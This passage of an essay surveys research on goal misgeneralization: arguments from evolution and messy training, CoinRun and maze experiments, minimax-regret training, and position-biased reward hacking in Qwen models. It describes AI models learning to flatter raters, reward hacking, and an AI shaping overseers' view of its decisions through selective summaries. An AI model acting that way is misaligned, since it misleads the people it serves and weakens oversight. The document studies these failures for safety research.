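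Goals may also generalize less well for economic reasons. Data about the world are cheaper and more plentiful than data about what people want, and for now companies probably profit more from making a system more capable than from making it more aligned. But overseers can inspect a network's internal activity and test it in simulated situations as often as they like, which no employer can do with an employee. How these advantages compare depends partly on how much effort companies choose to spend, so goals won't necessarily always generalize less well than capabilities.

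### What lowers the training loss

Training environments are messier than the ones engineers have in mind. They contain mislabelled data, software bugs and winning strategies that nobody thought of. In 2026 this became the starting point for another argument:

1. A real training environment always differs from its designers' picture of it.
2. General skill lowers the loss in almost any environment, including one that the designers got wrong.
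3. The intended values lower the loss only as far as the environment happens to reward them, and somewhere in a messy environment other values will score better.
4. So training produces skill in spite of the designers' mistakes, and replaces the intended values with others that score slightly better.

Flawed training can still make a model more capable. If an engineer wants a model to memorize weather records but accidentally trains it on the Spanish Wikipedia, it will know less about the weather than she hoped, but it will still know more than it did before. If she trains a model on a video game whose controls turn out to be much clumsier than she planned, it may learn the game more slowly than she hoped but still get better at staying coherent over long stretches. Even a model that cheats a good grading program has to become cleverer to do it.

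Training rewards capabilities, but it can select against the values we want when those values lower a model's score. For example, a model with something like human empathy working through ten million calculus exercises might spend part of its reasoning on whether this is a good use of its time, or whether its overseers think well of it. A model with odder values that let it attend only to calculus would do slightly better. Similarly, if raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, a model that tells them everything they want to hear would score higher than a sincere one.

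If this is right, training itself favours other goals over the intended values, before any distribution shift. The developers wouldn't see the problem in their own tests, because the model learned to match their idea of good behaviour. So the argument implies that the model will learn a wrong goal, though not which one. It applies to the way companies train models today, and it gets stronger as training relies more on long tasks in which a model acts freely, because engineers then find it harder to guess which behaviour will score best.

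The third premise probably overstates how much good values hurt performance. An assistant that wants to be helpful can still concentrate on calculus, just as a kind person can concentrate on a tax return. Training also makes small changes to an existing network, rather than comparing every possible set of values and picking the one that performs best. Rewarding a model for an action in some situation mostly makes it more likely to do similar things in similar situations. The empathetic model might just acquire a habit of not brooding over exercises and otherwise stay the same.

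That reply doesn't work as well for the agreeable model. When raters reward flattery, the sincere answer differs from the rewarded one, and no harmless habit would let the model give both. The damage depends on how often the two conflict and on whether the model learns to flatter only in those cases or more generally.

### Repairing one's own mistakes

A capable agent can also repair some of its own faults after training. Suppose that a quirk in the data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2, though it otherwise calculates logarithms correctly. When it later simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, the result makes no sense. It searches for the fault, finds the bad logarithm, and recalculates it without assuming that the answer starts with 2. The model corrects the error without outside help because the error interferes with its goal of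 simulating the bridge correctly.

Suppose that data meant to teach kindness also rewarded flattering the raters, and the model came to value both doing things that seem kind and making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may well notice this. But it can judge the desire for dependence only by its other desires, and no physical failure, such as a collapsing bridge, would show it that something is wrong. It might give up the flattery, give up the kindness, or combine the two into a new trait that nobody foresaw.

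The reasoning is that agents fix whatever interferes with pursuing their goals, and having the wrong goal doesn't interfere with pursuing it. As an agent gains experience, its skills should therefore improve while its wrong goals persist. People behave somewhat like this. A student whose adrenaline surges during a maths exam tries to calm down because the surge lowers her mark. But very few people are troubled that contraception has separated sex from reproduction, even though sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction.

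Developers might avoid this problem by making the model want the values they intended it to have. A mismatch would then be a mistake by the model's own standards, and the model would have the same reason to fix it as it had to fix the logarithm. Developers would have to instil that desire and make it strong enough to override the others, but this is still a much smaller task than instilling everything people care about. However, Soares and Yudkowsky expect growing competence to undermine this kind of deference, so the reply depends on showing that they are wrong about that.

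Half of this argument already applies to existing systems, since language models catch and correct errors during a task. The other half, about a system that examines its own desires and decides which to keep, is mainly about future systems. The argument predicts that an agent will tend to keep its dominant values, not that its goals will get worse. This would be good if developers got those values mostly right. For example, a model that cared a great deal about people and had a slight desire to flatter them might well decide to give up that desire.

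### Human evolution

Nearly everyone who makes these arguments appeals to the same example. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, and biologists measure this by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the effect an individual has on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives. Soares notes that our ancestors didn't eat or have sex because they had reasoned about fitness. They were hungry, and sex felt good. Their descendants eventually understood fitness perfectly well, and went on to invent condoms. The analogy runs:

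1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for a single outcome, genetic fitness.
2. This eventually produced general intelligence.
3. Human intelligence worked far outside the ancestral environment, even on the Moon, but people did not adopt fitness as their goal.
4. Training a neural network is also optimization for a single outcome, so we should expect something similar.

Yudkowsky gives the example great weight because it is the only known case in which an optimization process has produced a general intelligence.

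Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, objects that humans have been extremely successful in evolutionary terms. By his estimate, our species has been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape. If intelligence regularly turned species away from reproducing, he argues, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by intelligent dinosaurs that stopped having young. He judges success by the result, regardless of whether anyone consciously pursues fitness.

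A commenter responded with a thought experiment about two genes. Animals that carry gene A reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy of A makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects. A spreads until every animal has it and B disappears, even if this drives the species to extinction. Selection within a species therefore favours genes that become more common relative to others, so the size of the human population is the wrong measure of success. Cannell replied that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. The commenter seems right about the main direction of selection, at least where the environment can support only a fixed number of animals. Cannell is right that a creature can serve a goal without having it in mind. But a developer would still want to know whether it will keep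 serving the goal, and people who can choose how many children to have often choose few.

Katja Grace has also defended the optimistic reading. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse*, summarizes her case and Cannell's together. Most countries have birth rates well below replacement, but most people still want children, humanity hasn't died out, and our descendants might settle the universe. On this account, humans kept a good part of the goal, so the example would be weaker evidence for pessimism than Soares needs.

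Quintin Pope disputes the fourth premise because he thinks evolution is too different from AI training to tell us anything about it. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up a brain that starts learning from scratch. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes more than a billion in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. For most of history, nearly all of that learning was lost when the person died. Then culture allowed people to pass some of it on, and progress became enormously faster. AI companies don't throw away a billion steps of learning for each one they keep, so they can't get a similar speedup by starting to preserve what was being lost.

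The comparison between ancestral and modern people has a related problem. A woman living in a city today grew up and acquired her tastes there. In machine-learning terms, she and her ancestor are products of two separate training runs, so comparing them doesn't show how one trained system responds to new inputs.

These objections greatly weaken evolution as evidence about today's training. They don't show that neural networks' goals generalize well, only that we can't learn much about this from humans' use of contraception. Pope does allow that AI could advance very quickly through either of two mechanisms, one of which is AI systems gathering new training data for themselves. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) points out that Pope credits the same mechanisms for humans' rapid advance. Pope grants a resemblance but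 expects a smaller jump, since neither mechanism would suddenly introduce a learning process many times faster than any before it.

### Systems that cause their own distribution shift

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. He prefers to compare the genome with the code that researchers write, and a person's lifetime of learning with a training run. To keep what he thinks is sound in the evolution analogy, he imagines a demigod called Ev who designs the human brain 100,000 years ago.

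Ev wants people to have high genetic fitness. She can't make them want it explicitly, so she gives them a powerful ability to learn and drives that work well in the Africa of the time. Injuries hurt, sugar tastes good, and new places are interesting. She tests groups of people, adjusts the design until they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are eating ice cream, taking hormonal birth control, and satisfying their love of exploration with video games. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take a drug to reduce it.

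These people created their unfamiliar environment themselves by producing ideas, keeping those that worked and building on them. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Their knowledge kept pace with the shift because experiments and consistency checks can expose false ideas in any field, including fields that didn't exist a century ago, but their desires had no such check.

So far, the bookkeeping assistant's new situations have come from outside, as when a founder uploads an unusual plan. If the company let it run the whole business for a year, the assistant could create new situations itself by designing new products, attracting a different kind of customer and choosing who rates its work. Each decision would take it further from the cases its training covered. A longer list of test questions wouldn't solve this, because which questions matter would depend on ideas the assistant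 hasn't had yet.

Byrnes's story implies that there will be surprises, but he doesn't claim that they must be bad. If people replaced their DNA with a more durable molecule, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had wanted. Ice cream, video games and social media all stimulate people's drives more directly than what came before, and he suspects that a civilization with enough time and technology drifts in that direction even if most individuals would rather it didn't (most don't want cocaine, for instance). His guess about where goals might go is based on a single history.

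Byrnes says his argument is about future systems. In January 2025 he judged that publicly available models could not produce, select and accumulate ideas by themselves to any significant degree. He noted that a person who discovers a mistake can permanently revise her beliefs, while a model could build on its discoveries only within the text it was processing or when developers retrained it. The boundary may be less clear than this suggests, because an agent that keeps notes between sessions already accumulates some information, even if its weights never change. Still, good behaviour by a system that doesn't yet learn in this open-ended way is weak evidence of how one that does would behave.

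Unlike Ev, developers can also inspect a network's internals, test it in simulations and write down in detail what they want. Byrnes favours testing before release, but doubts that it can provide much confidence about a system that will later have ideas its testers never had. He also considers giving AI humanlike social and moral drives and then accepting whatever it comes to value, much as each generation hands the world to the next. He doesn't expect current training to produce such drives by default.

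Byrnes takes supervision during use more seriously, because Ev was away for 100,000 years, while an AI company can supervise its system every day. If people review each new discovery and say what they want in light of it, they supply new counter-examples as fast as the system's situation changes. He doubts this arrangement will last, because people do much of the selecting and accumulating only while the models can't do it alone.

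## Have trained agents kept their skills and lost their goal?

The basic failure is easy to produce in a video game, though the arguments for expecting wrong goals are mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Langosco and colleagues gave the first explicit examples of it in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a neural network acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned reward.

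Their agents saw only the pixels on the screen and played adapted games from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. A typical agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The researchers then changed one thing about the levels and watched what the agent did without further training.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places instead, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

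Counting coins is a poor measure of an agent's goal, because the coin often lies on the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead could easily come from its skill at staying alive. In one level it jumped against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it.

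The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which it could walk through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

They also examined the part of the network called the "critic", which predicts how much reward is still to come. Training uses these predictions to judge the moves chosen by another part, the "actor". Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, its prediction was highest just before the agent reached the wall. So the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, although the reward was for reaching a coin. Anyone who had inspected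 only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall. The two parts shared most of their network, so sharing features did not guarantee that they learned the same proxy.

### A formal definition

An agent that misses the coin could simply be lost, so Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that excludes this case. Under their definition, a goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns a low reward in the new environment and, on average over its behaviour there,

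$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

These are the two probabilities from Orseau, McGill and Legg's method, so the inequality means that candidate goals explain the behaviour better than simple mechanical rules do. Requiring low reward excludes agents that did what their developers wanted, and the inequality excludes agents that are just confused, because a mechanical rule explains their wandering at least as well as any goal does.

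We can use the same quantities to infer which goal the agent has. By Bayes' rule, the probability of goal $R$ after seeing the behaviour is proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The first factor is the probability that an agent with that goal would behave this way, and the second is how plausible the goal was beforehand. If an agent runs past coin after coin, "reach the coin" becomes very improbable as its goal and "reach the right-hand end" becomes quite probable.

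The Procgen games are too complex for this calculation, so the researchers watched the agents and proposed a goal that fit their behavior. They acknowledge that other goals might also fit, which is why the test with the permeable wall was useful.

### Corners, gems and keys

In the researchers' first maze game, a mouse searches for cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved it, the mouse still went to that corner. Much as in CoinRun, the agent sought a place instead of an object.

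The second maze experiment made the agent choose between color and shape. In training, the target was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time ($n = 102$), excluding mazes where the only route to the gem led through the line. It is debatable whether this was a mistake, since the training reward did not distinguish between seeking yellow objects and seeking lines, and a person with the same training might also choose the gem. The experiment does show that the agent had a strong preference that the reward had not specified.

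In the third game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The agent had come to pursue keys, which were originally only a means to the reward. Collecting keys didn't match the reward perfectly in training, unlike reaching the corner or the right-hand end in the earlier games.

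Researchers have since tried to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as red crosses or black rings in mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

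The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, although nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the yellow gem result. This may be because a screen stores colour in red, green and blue channels, and yellow uses two of them. A red line shares only one of those channels with a yellow line, while a yellow gem shares both. An apparent preference for colour may therefore depend on how many channels the objects share. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed up the gem experiment with other colours and backgrounds, including tests in which a line matched a white gem in one, two or all three channels.

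Brown and Young also found that goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. They explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of what its features contribute,

$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's features, $w$ holds what training has taught the agent to value, and $S$ describes how readily each feature catches on. Training on an object raises $w$ until that object's value reaches a fixed target. Suppose an agent first learns to find red crosses and then trains on red rings. Red already brings the red ring part of the way to the target, so the agent learns to value the ring shape less than it would have done from scratch. Nothing in the second stage removes the value of the cross.

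The model also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages, even though its parameters were fitted only to agents trained in one. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects the agent trained on. The results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence. It isn't known whether a language model's post-training stages interact in the same way.

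### The variety that helps

Langosco and colleagues state two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be diverse enough to produce robust skill, because an agent that has only memorized a sequence of moves will fail at everything in a new level. Second, some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not afterward. Even when both conditions hold, an agent might still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm, and the researchers expect proxies to have an advantage when they use simpler features or provide more frequent feedback than the intended goal.

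In these games, the failure could occur only if the agent's skills were robust. Finding that an agent copes well with new levels therefore does nothing to rule the failure out, and doesn't show that its goal is robust.

The 100,000 CoinRun levels varied in their platforms, enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always beside the end wall. The agent could therefore learn to handle unfamiliar levels without learning whether its goal was to reach the coin or the wall. The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Agents trained with a share of just 2% were much better at pursuing the coin, and larger shares helped more.

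The maze with the cheese gave a less encouraging result. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents improved as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until it was quite large. Perhaps when the cheese is only a few squares from the corner, going to the corner first reduces an agent's reward too little to discourage the habit.

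Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare counter-examples may not be enough to rule out a proxy goal. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that the proxy fails in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that always follows the proxy then scores at most $\alpha$ below the best possible average. Real training stops short of that best average, say within $\varepsilon$ of it, so if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can produce the proxy-following agent. For instance, with counter-examples in 1% of levels, the agent might average 0.99, and training that tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 could end with this agent. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since it doesn't model which solutions training tends to find.

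Their remedy is to stop sampling levels from a fixed mixture and let an adversary choose them. The adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, which means that it scores far below what was achievable:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected score of agent $\pi$ in level $\theta$. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary chooses more of those levels until running to the corner scores poorly. An ideal agent that can see the whole level could play every level perfectly and have zero regret whatever the adversary did. An agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that ideal is therefore guaranteed an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training.

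Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three simplified mazes. They varied the share of levels designed to separate the goal from the proxy from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents in two of the mazes followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third maze, 1% was enough to prevent this, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general threshold.

The adversaries generally did better. In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, every adversarial method produced the intended goal at a share of 1%. The strongest version worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, but it had the unrealistic advantage of a separate program that calculated the best achievable score in each level. Without that program, an adversary has to estimate the best score from the agent's highest score so far. In the game with keys and chests, this estimate was so misleading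 that one adversarial method did worse than ordinary training.

An adversary also needs suitable levels to choose from, or a way to make them. In an additional experiment, an adversary that could edit levels prevented the failure even when the original mixture had no counter-examples, but only if its edits could separate the proxy from the goal. The guarantee assumes, too, that the reward is correct in the levels the adversary finds. The bookkeeping company would therefore need a system that writes flawed business plans as if from hopeful founders, and accountants who reliably mark down the flattering replies.

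Armstrong and colleagues tried to reduce how much new feedback an agent needs. Their CoinRun agent trained as usual, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, saving images but receiving no reward. An algorithm compared these images with the rewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. In another version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the coin one. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

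This is a real gain over 59.13%, and asking a person to choose between explicit hypotheses is an attractive idea. The paper's subtitle claims to have solved goal misgeneralization, which seems premature. The algorithm is proprietary, the researchers include staff of the company that developed it, and the agent had already trained on levels like those in the test. CoinRun also has one obvious proxy, so two hypotheses were enough. A company training a language assistant can't assume the right goal will be among the first two candidates.

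### From small networks to pretrained ones

These experiments show that a network can keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal even when its reward was correct throughout training. They give almost no information about how often this happens, because the researchers deliberately built the proxies into the levels.

Researchers had to work hard to produce some of these failures. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about the 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues, describes how the researchers produced their examples. They wanted an agent that would learn to collect shields as protection from monsters and keep doing so later, when it should have been collecting apples. At first the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so they made the monsters faster. The agent that followed a bad guide through coloured spheres needed no such adjustments.

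Their language-model case succeeded immediately. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, worked examples in which it asked for the values of unknown quantities and then evaluated an expression. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked redundant questions, such as "What's 6?". It seems to have learned to ask questions as part of the task, although they were useful only for filling in missing values. Another attempt failed. The researchers suspected that a model accustomed to summarizing news would invent facts when it summarized essays that contained none. It sometimes did, but its behaviour was too strange overall for them to attribute a simple goal to it.

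A commenter on the post objected that these are failures of capability. Gopher may just have continued a pattern, and a network that has never seen a coin away from a wall may have no idea what a coin is. Langosco and colleagues themselves allow that their agent might not recognize the coin in a new place. Their networks started from random weights and learned everything from the game, so "get the coin" may never have been available as a goal. Putting the coin in random places both teaches a network to see it separately and rewards the network for reaching it, so the 2% result can't show which of the two was missing. The objection doesn't remove the danger, since the agent's skill still served the wrong end. But it does limit what the games can tell us about pretrained models, which already represent coins and much else. (Researchers have also used such models to supply the reward.)

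In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a rough equivalent of CoinRun on pretrained language models. They trained the models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 problems with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When trained on shuffled answers instead, the same model got about 67% right.

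The models may still have been able to do the maths. In 66% of cases, the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option even though its reasoning supported the correct answer, according to a second language model acting as judge. A stricter check, which only looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. Even by the lower figure, the model often failed to select an answer it had worked out.

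"Choose A" is a simple mechanical rule, and it is doubtful whether it counts as a goal. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the device explanation might well fit better. But another test suggests that the rule could override other preferences. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful act and honest work. After the biased training, it chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. They used only one such prompt.

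Pretraining protected some models much better than others. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B mostly kept solving the problems, whereas Llama 3.1-8B fell to 31% accuracy and chose A 94% of the time. Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers restored several models, but not always outside maths. In two of its three training runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84% of 50 questions on other subjects.

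## Why might goals inherit the robustness of pretrained representations?

The CoinRun agent learned everything it knew from the game, so it may never have had the concept of a coin. A pretrained language model has that concept before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. It can also recognize when a founder hopes for good news and explain the difference between pleasing him and helping him. Some researchers think that goals trained into such a model will generalize well for this reason.

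One argument is that a system can only pursue what it can represent, so its goals must use concepts it has. The goal "help the user", for example, uses the concepts of a user, their interests and harm. If pretraining gives a model robust versions of those concepts, and the model's goal refers to them, the goal applies wherever the concepts do. A man who brings a business plan to a bookkeeping assistant is an unusual user, but a model with a good concept of harm will recognize that falsely endorsing the plan could harm him.

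Soares's argument treated an agent's predictions, $P(s \mid a)$, and its values, $U(s)$, as separate parts, so that improving one did nothing for the other. In a neural network the two can share a representation. Let $\phi(s)$ be the features that encode outcome $s$, and let the goal be a function of those features:

$$U(s) = u(\phi(s)).$$

Suppose that $u$ favours outcomes in which the user knows the truth about his revenue. Further pretraining may make the network better at recognizing such outcomes in odd spreadsheets, or in languages the accountants never used. This improves the network's predictions and also extends its goal to new cases, without any change to $u$.

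However, the formula applies to any $u$. If $u$ favours outcomes in which the user is pleased, better features help the assistant flatter the user more reliably. A good representation allows the intended goal to be specified more precisely, but training still has to select the right features. The optimists' arguments are mostly about why this selection should be easy.

Ev, the demigod in Byrnes's story, struggled to give people goals that generalize. A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse* suggests that this is because DNA has room only for simple signals, such as a sweet taste, and goals based on simple signals don't generalize well. Concepts exist in order to generalize, so goals based on concepts should do better. Another commenter compares how much instruction people and language models get. Ev gave people a few crude desires, while language models have presumably read millions of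 anecdotes with other people's reactions to them, as well as court judgments and thousands of philosophy books.

### Is judging easier than doing?

Beren Millidge made a detailed case for this view in 2024, after noticing a paper on human feedback in which the researchers guessed that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it helps to train. He thinks this is true of judging in general, and that alignment will therefore probably generalize further than capabilities.

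One argument starts from the fact that developers have rarely had to put much effort into building reward models. They often just add a small network, or even a single linear layer, to a large pretrained model. If such a small readout can judge answers well, most of the information it uses must already be in the representation. That seems right, but a readout that scores agreeableness can be just as small as one that scores correctness, so we can't tell from its size which one training will produce.

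Millidge also argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, much as checking a proof is easier than finding one. In summarizing this view, Byrnes notes that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is against making one. People can therefore give an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

This may be the best of the arguments, but it assumes that the judge can see the outcome. Byrnes points out that an AI that understands a situation better than its overseers also chooses which facts and analogies to give them, so it can make the same plan look good or bad. Anyone can reject an obvious harm such as a plague, but an accountant who reads the assistant's summary of a year's decisions is judging the summary rather than the decisions.

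Millidge also argues that people discuss their values constantly, so a model learns about values as a by-product of learning to predict text. Models have since become better at this. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* claims that a current model's answer to almost any moral problem will be more sensible and sophisticated than most people's, and invites readers to test this with their own dilemmas.

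Caution is also cheaper for values than for skills. An agent that isn't sure how to do something has to experiment, and it can experiment too little or too much. An agent that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can usually assume that it is bad and lose little. We could build this into a score by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\text{cautious score}(s) = \text{estimated value}(s) - k \cdot \text{uncertainty}(s).$$

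With a large $k$, the assistant avoids outcomes it doesn't understand. It may also refuse to discuss the business plan at all, which would do little to help the man. A bigger problem is that caution only works when the assistant is aware of its uncertainty. Agreeable answers earned full marks in every case it trained on, so it could be confident that another agreeable answer is good.

Finally, Millidge appeals to human experience. People often don't know what they want, or can't get it, but they rarely mistake a bad outcome for a good one. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it. This is true, but a child judges outcomes by her own wants, so she has no other set of values to get wrong. The bookkeeping company is like her parents, who want her to care about particular things.

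### Alignment by default

Even if a model has good concepts, training has to connect its goal to the right one. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) describes how this might happen without special effort. Wentworth begins with a computer model that simulates every molecule in some humans. It would predict everything they did, so in a sense it would contain their values. But to use those values as a goal, someone would have to find them in the simulation.

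The same is true of trees, yet neural networks trained to predict often have a single neuron, or a simple pattern of activity, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarizes the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The exact position of each molecule in a tree has no detectable effect on anything far away, so a predictor with limited capacity benefits from keeping the summary and discarding the rest. Different networks should then arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would have a simple representation of human values at about 70%.

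Post-training could then point to that representation with relatively few examples. One reviewer of the essay imagines a stranger who shares no language with you and points at one power outlet, then another. You would assume he means power outlets, although "places to keep a screwdriver away from" fits just as well.

Wentworth's proposal works only if the ratings are imperfect. Ratings always reflect the process that produced them, including any fatigue among the raters, so a system that modelled this process exactly would score best. But if the ratings are noisy enough, the system can't learn the process, and it may do well by relying on its existing concept of human values instead. The ratings therefore have to be accurate enough to point to that concept but too noisy to reveal how people produced them. Wentworth says ratings that meet both conditions may not exist.

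A model can easily learn mistakes that follow a simple pattern, such as all coming after four o'clock, so Wentworth's proposal requires mistakes that are closer to random. As models improve, they find more of the patterns, so presumably fewer mistakes have a pattern that is too hard to learn.

He gave this step a 10 to 20% chance of working, even if the model does represent human values. For the whole path, he estimated about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expected it to fail because developers would try many objectives and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, which would select for systems that looked good to them. If it did work, the system would have roughly the right values and could design its successor without compounding earlier errors, but nobody could be sure that it had worked.

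Wentworth later clarified a point that he says nearly everyone had missed. He is confident that the things people care about, such as trees and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values are, because values differ between cultures far more than ideas of what a tree is. The reviewer with the power outlets similarly argues that "human values", as people ordinarily use the phrase, covers many contradictory things, and that an AI that maximized what the phrase means in the average YouTube video might produce little besides displays of virtue.

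According to another reviewer, the part of the argument that still holds is that a model needs fewer labelled examples to learn human values if those values are simple to describe using patterns it has already learned from unlabelled observations. The model still needs some labelled examples, and somebody has to make an assumption about how the labels relate to what people value.

The most serious difficulty is that pretraining also makes proxies easier to describe. The web contains a lot of writing about flattery, approval, and how AI companies collect ratings, so a good predictor of web text needs a robust concept of what a rater would like. In the earlier description-length notation, expanding the system's existing knowledge $K$ can reduce both $L(g \mid K)$ for the intended goal and $L(h \mid K)$ for the proxy. Only the difference between them affects which is more probable, and "what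 the rater would approve of" could well be the more natural concept.

### Pretrained models as judges

In 2023 Juan Rocamonde and colleagues tested part of the optimistic view by using CLIP, a pretrained model, to supply the reward for training a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. They described each pose in one sentence and gave the humanoid more reward when its image matched that sentence more closely, as measured by CLIP. Larger CLIP models made better reward models, and the failures came from known weaknesses of these models, such as poor spatial reasoning. So a better representation did lead to a more reliable reward. This is progress against reward misspecification, but it doesn't show what goal the humanoid's own network had learned.

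Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, targeted the learned goal more directly. They used Langosco and colleagues' maze game, in which a mouse learns to run to the upper right corner because the cheese is always in or near it. Partway through training, they gave GPT-4 records of the mouse's behaviour and asked how the mouse's goal might fail to generalize. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's responses identified that the mouse couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location.

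The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of these runs, and a reward model was trained on its preferences. The mouse then trained again, only in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the game's own reward.

This improved the mouse's performance on randomly placed cheese in seven of the ten versions of the experiment, which differed in how far the cheese could be from the corner during training. The gain was largest when the cheese varied within a region of size 4, and there was no gain when the cheese was always in the corner. The reward model could penalize the mouse for running to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, but in those training mazes the cheese was never elsewhere. Similarly, a reward model that recognized flattery perfectly would do little for an assistant that only answered people who wanted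 their figures checked during training.

The experiment is also evidence that judging a solution is easier than producing one. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the 50 mazes it tried, and none that needed more than three moves, but it correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese 77% of the time. The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because half of the paths reached the cheese and guessing would have scored about 50%.

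*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) studied ten leading reward models, all of which started as either Llama or Gemma, the language models from Meta and Google. The reward models scored a large set of words as possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma ones to words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Gemma model scored "Love" highest and the Llama model scored "Freedom" highest.

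The difference was already there in the pretrained models, before any human feedback. In all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models compared, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the Llama model leaned toward "Freedom" and the Gemma model toward "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

To find out whether training on human preferences would remove the gap, they trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. After 77,000 comparisons the gap had narrowed but not closed, and most of the narrowing came in the first third of training. Bringing Llama and Gemma close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and even 100,000 didn't close the gap between either of them and Qwen, a third model family. A pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly, perhaps because those researchers used a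 method that deliberately preserved more of the original model.

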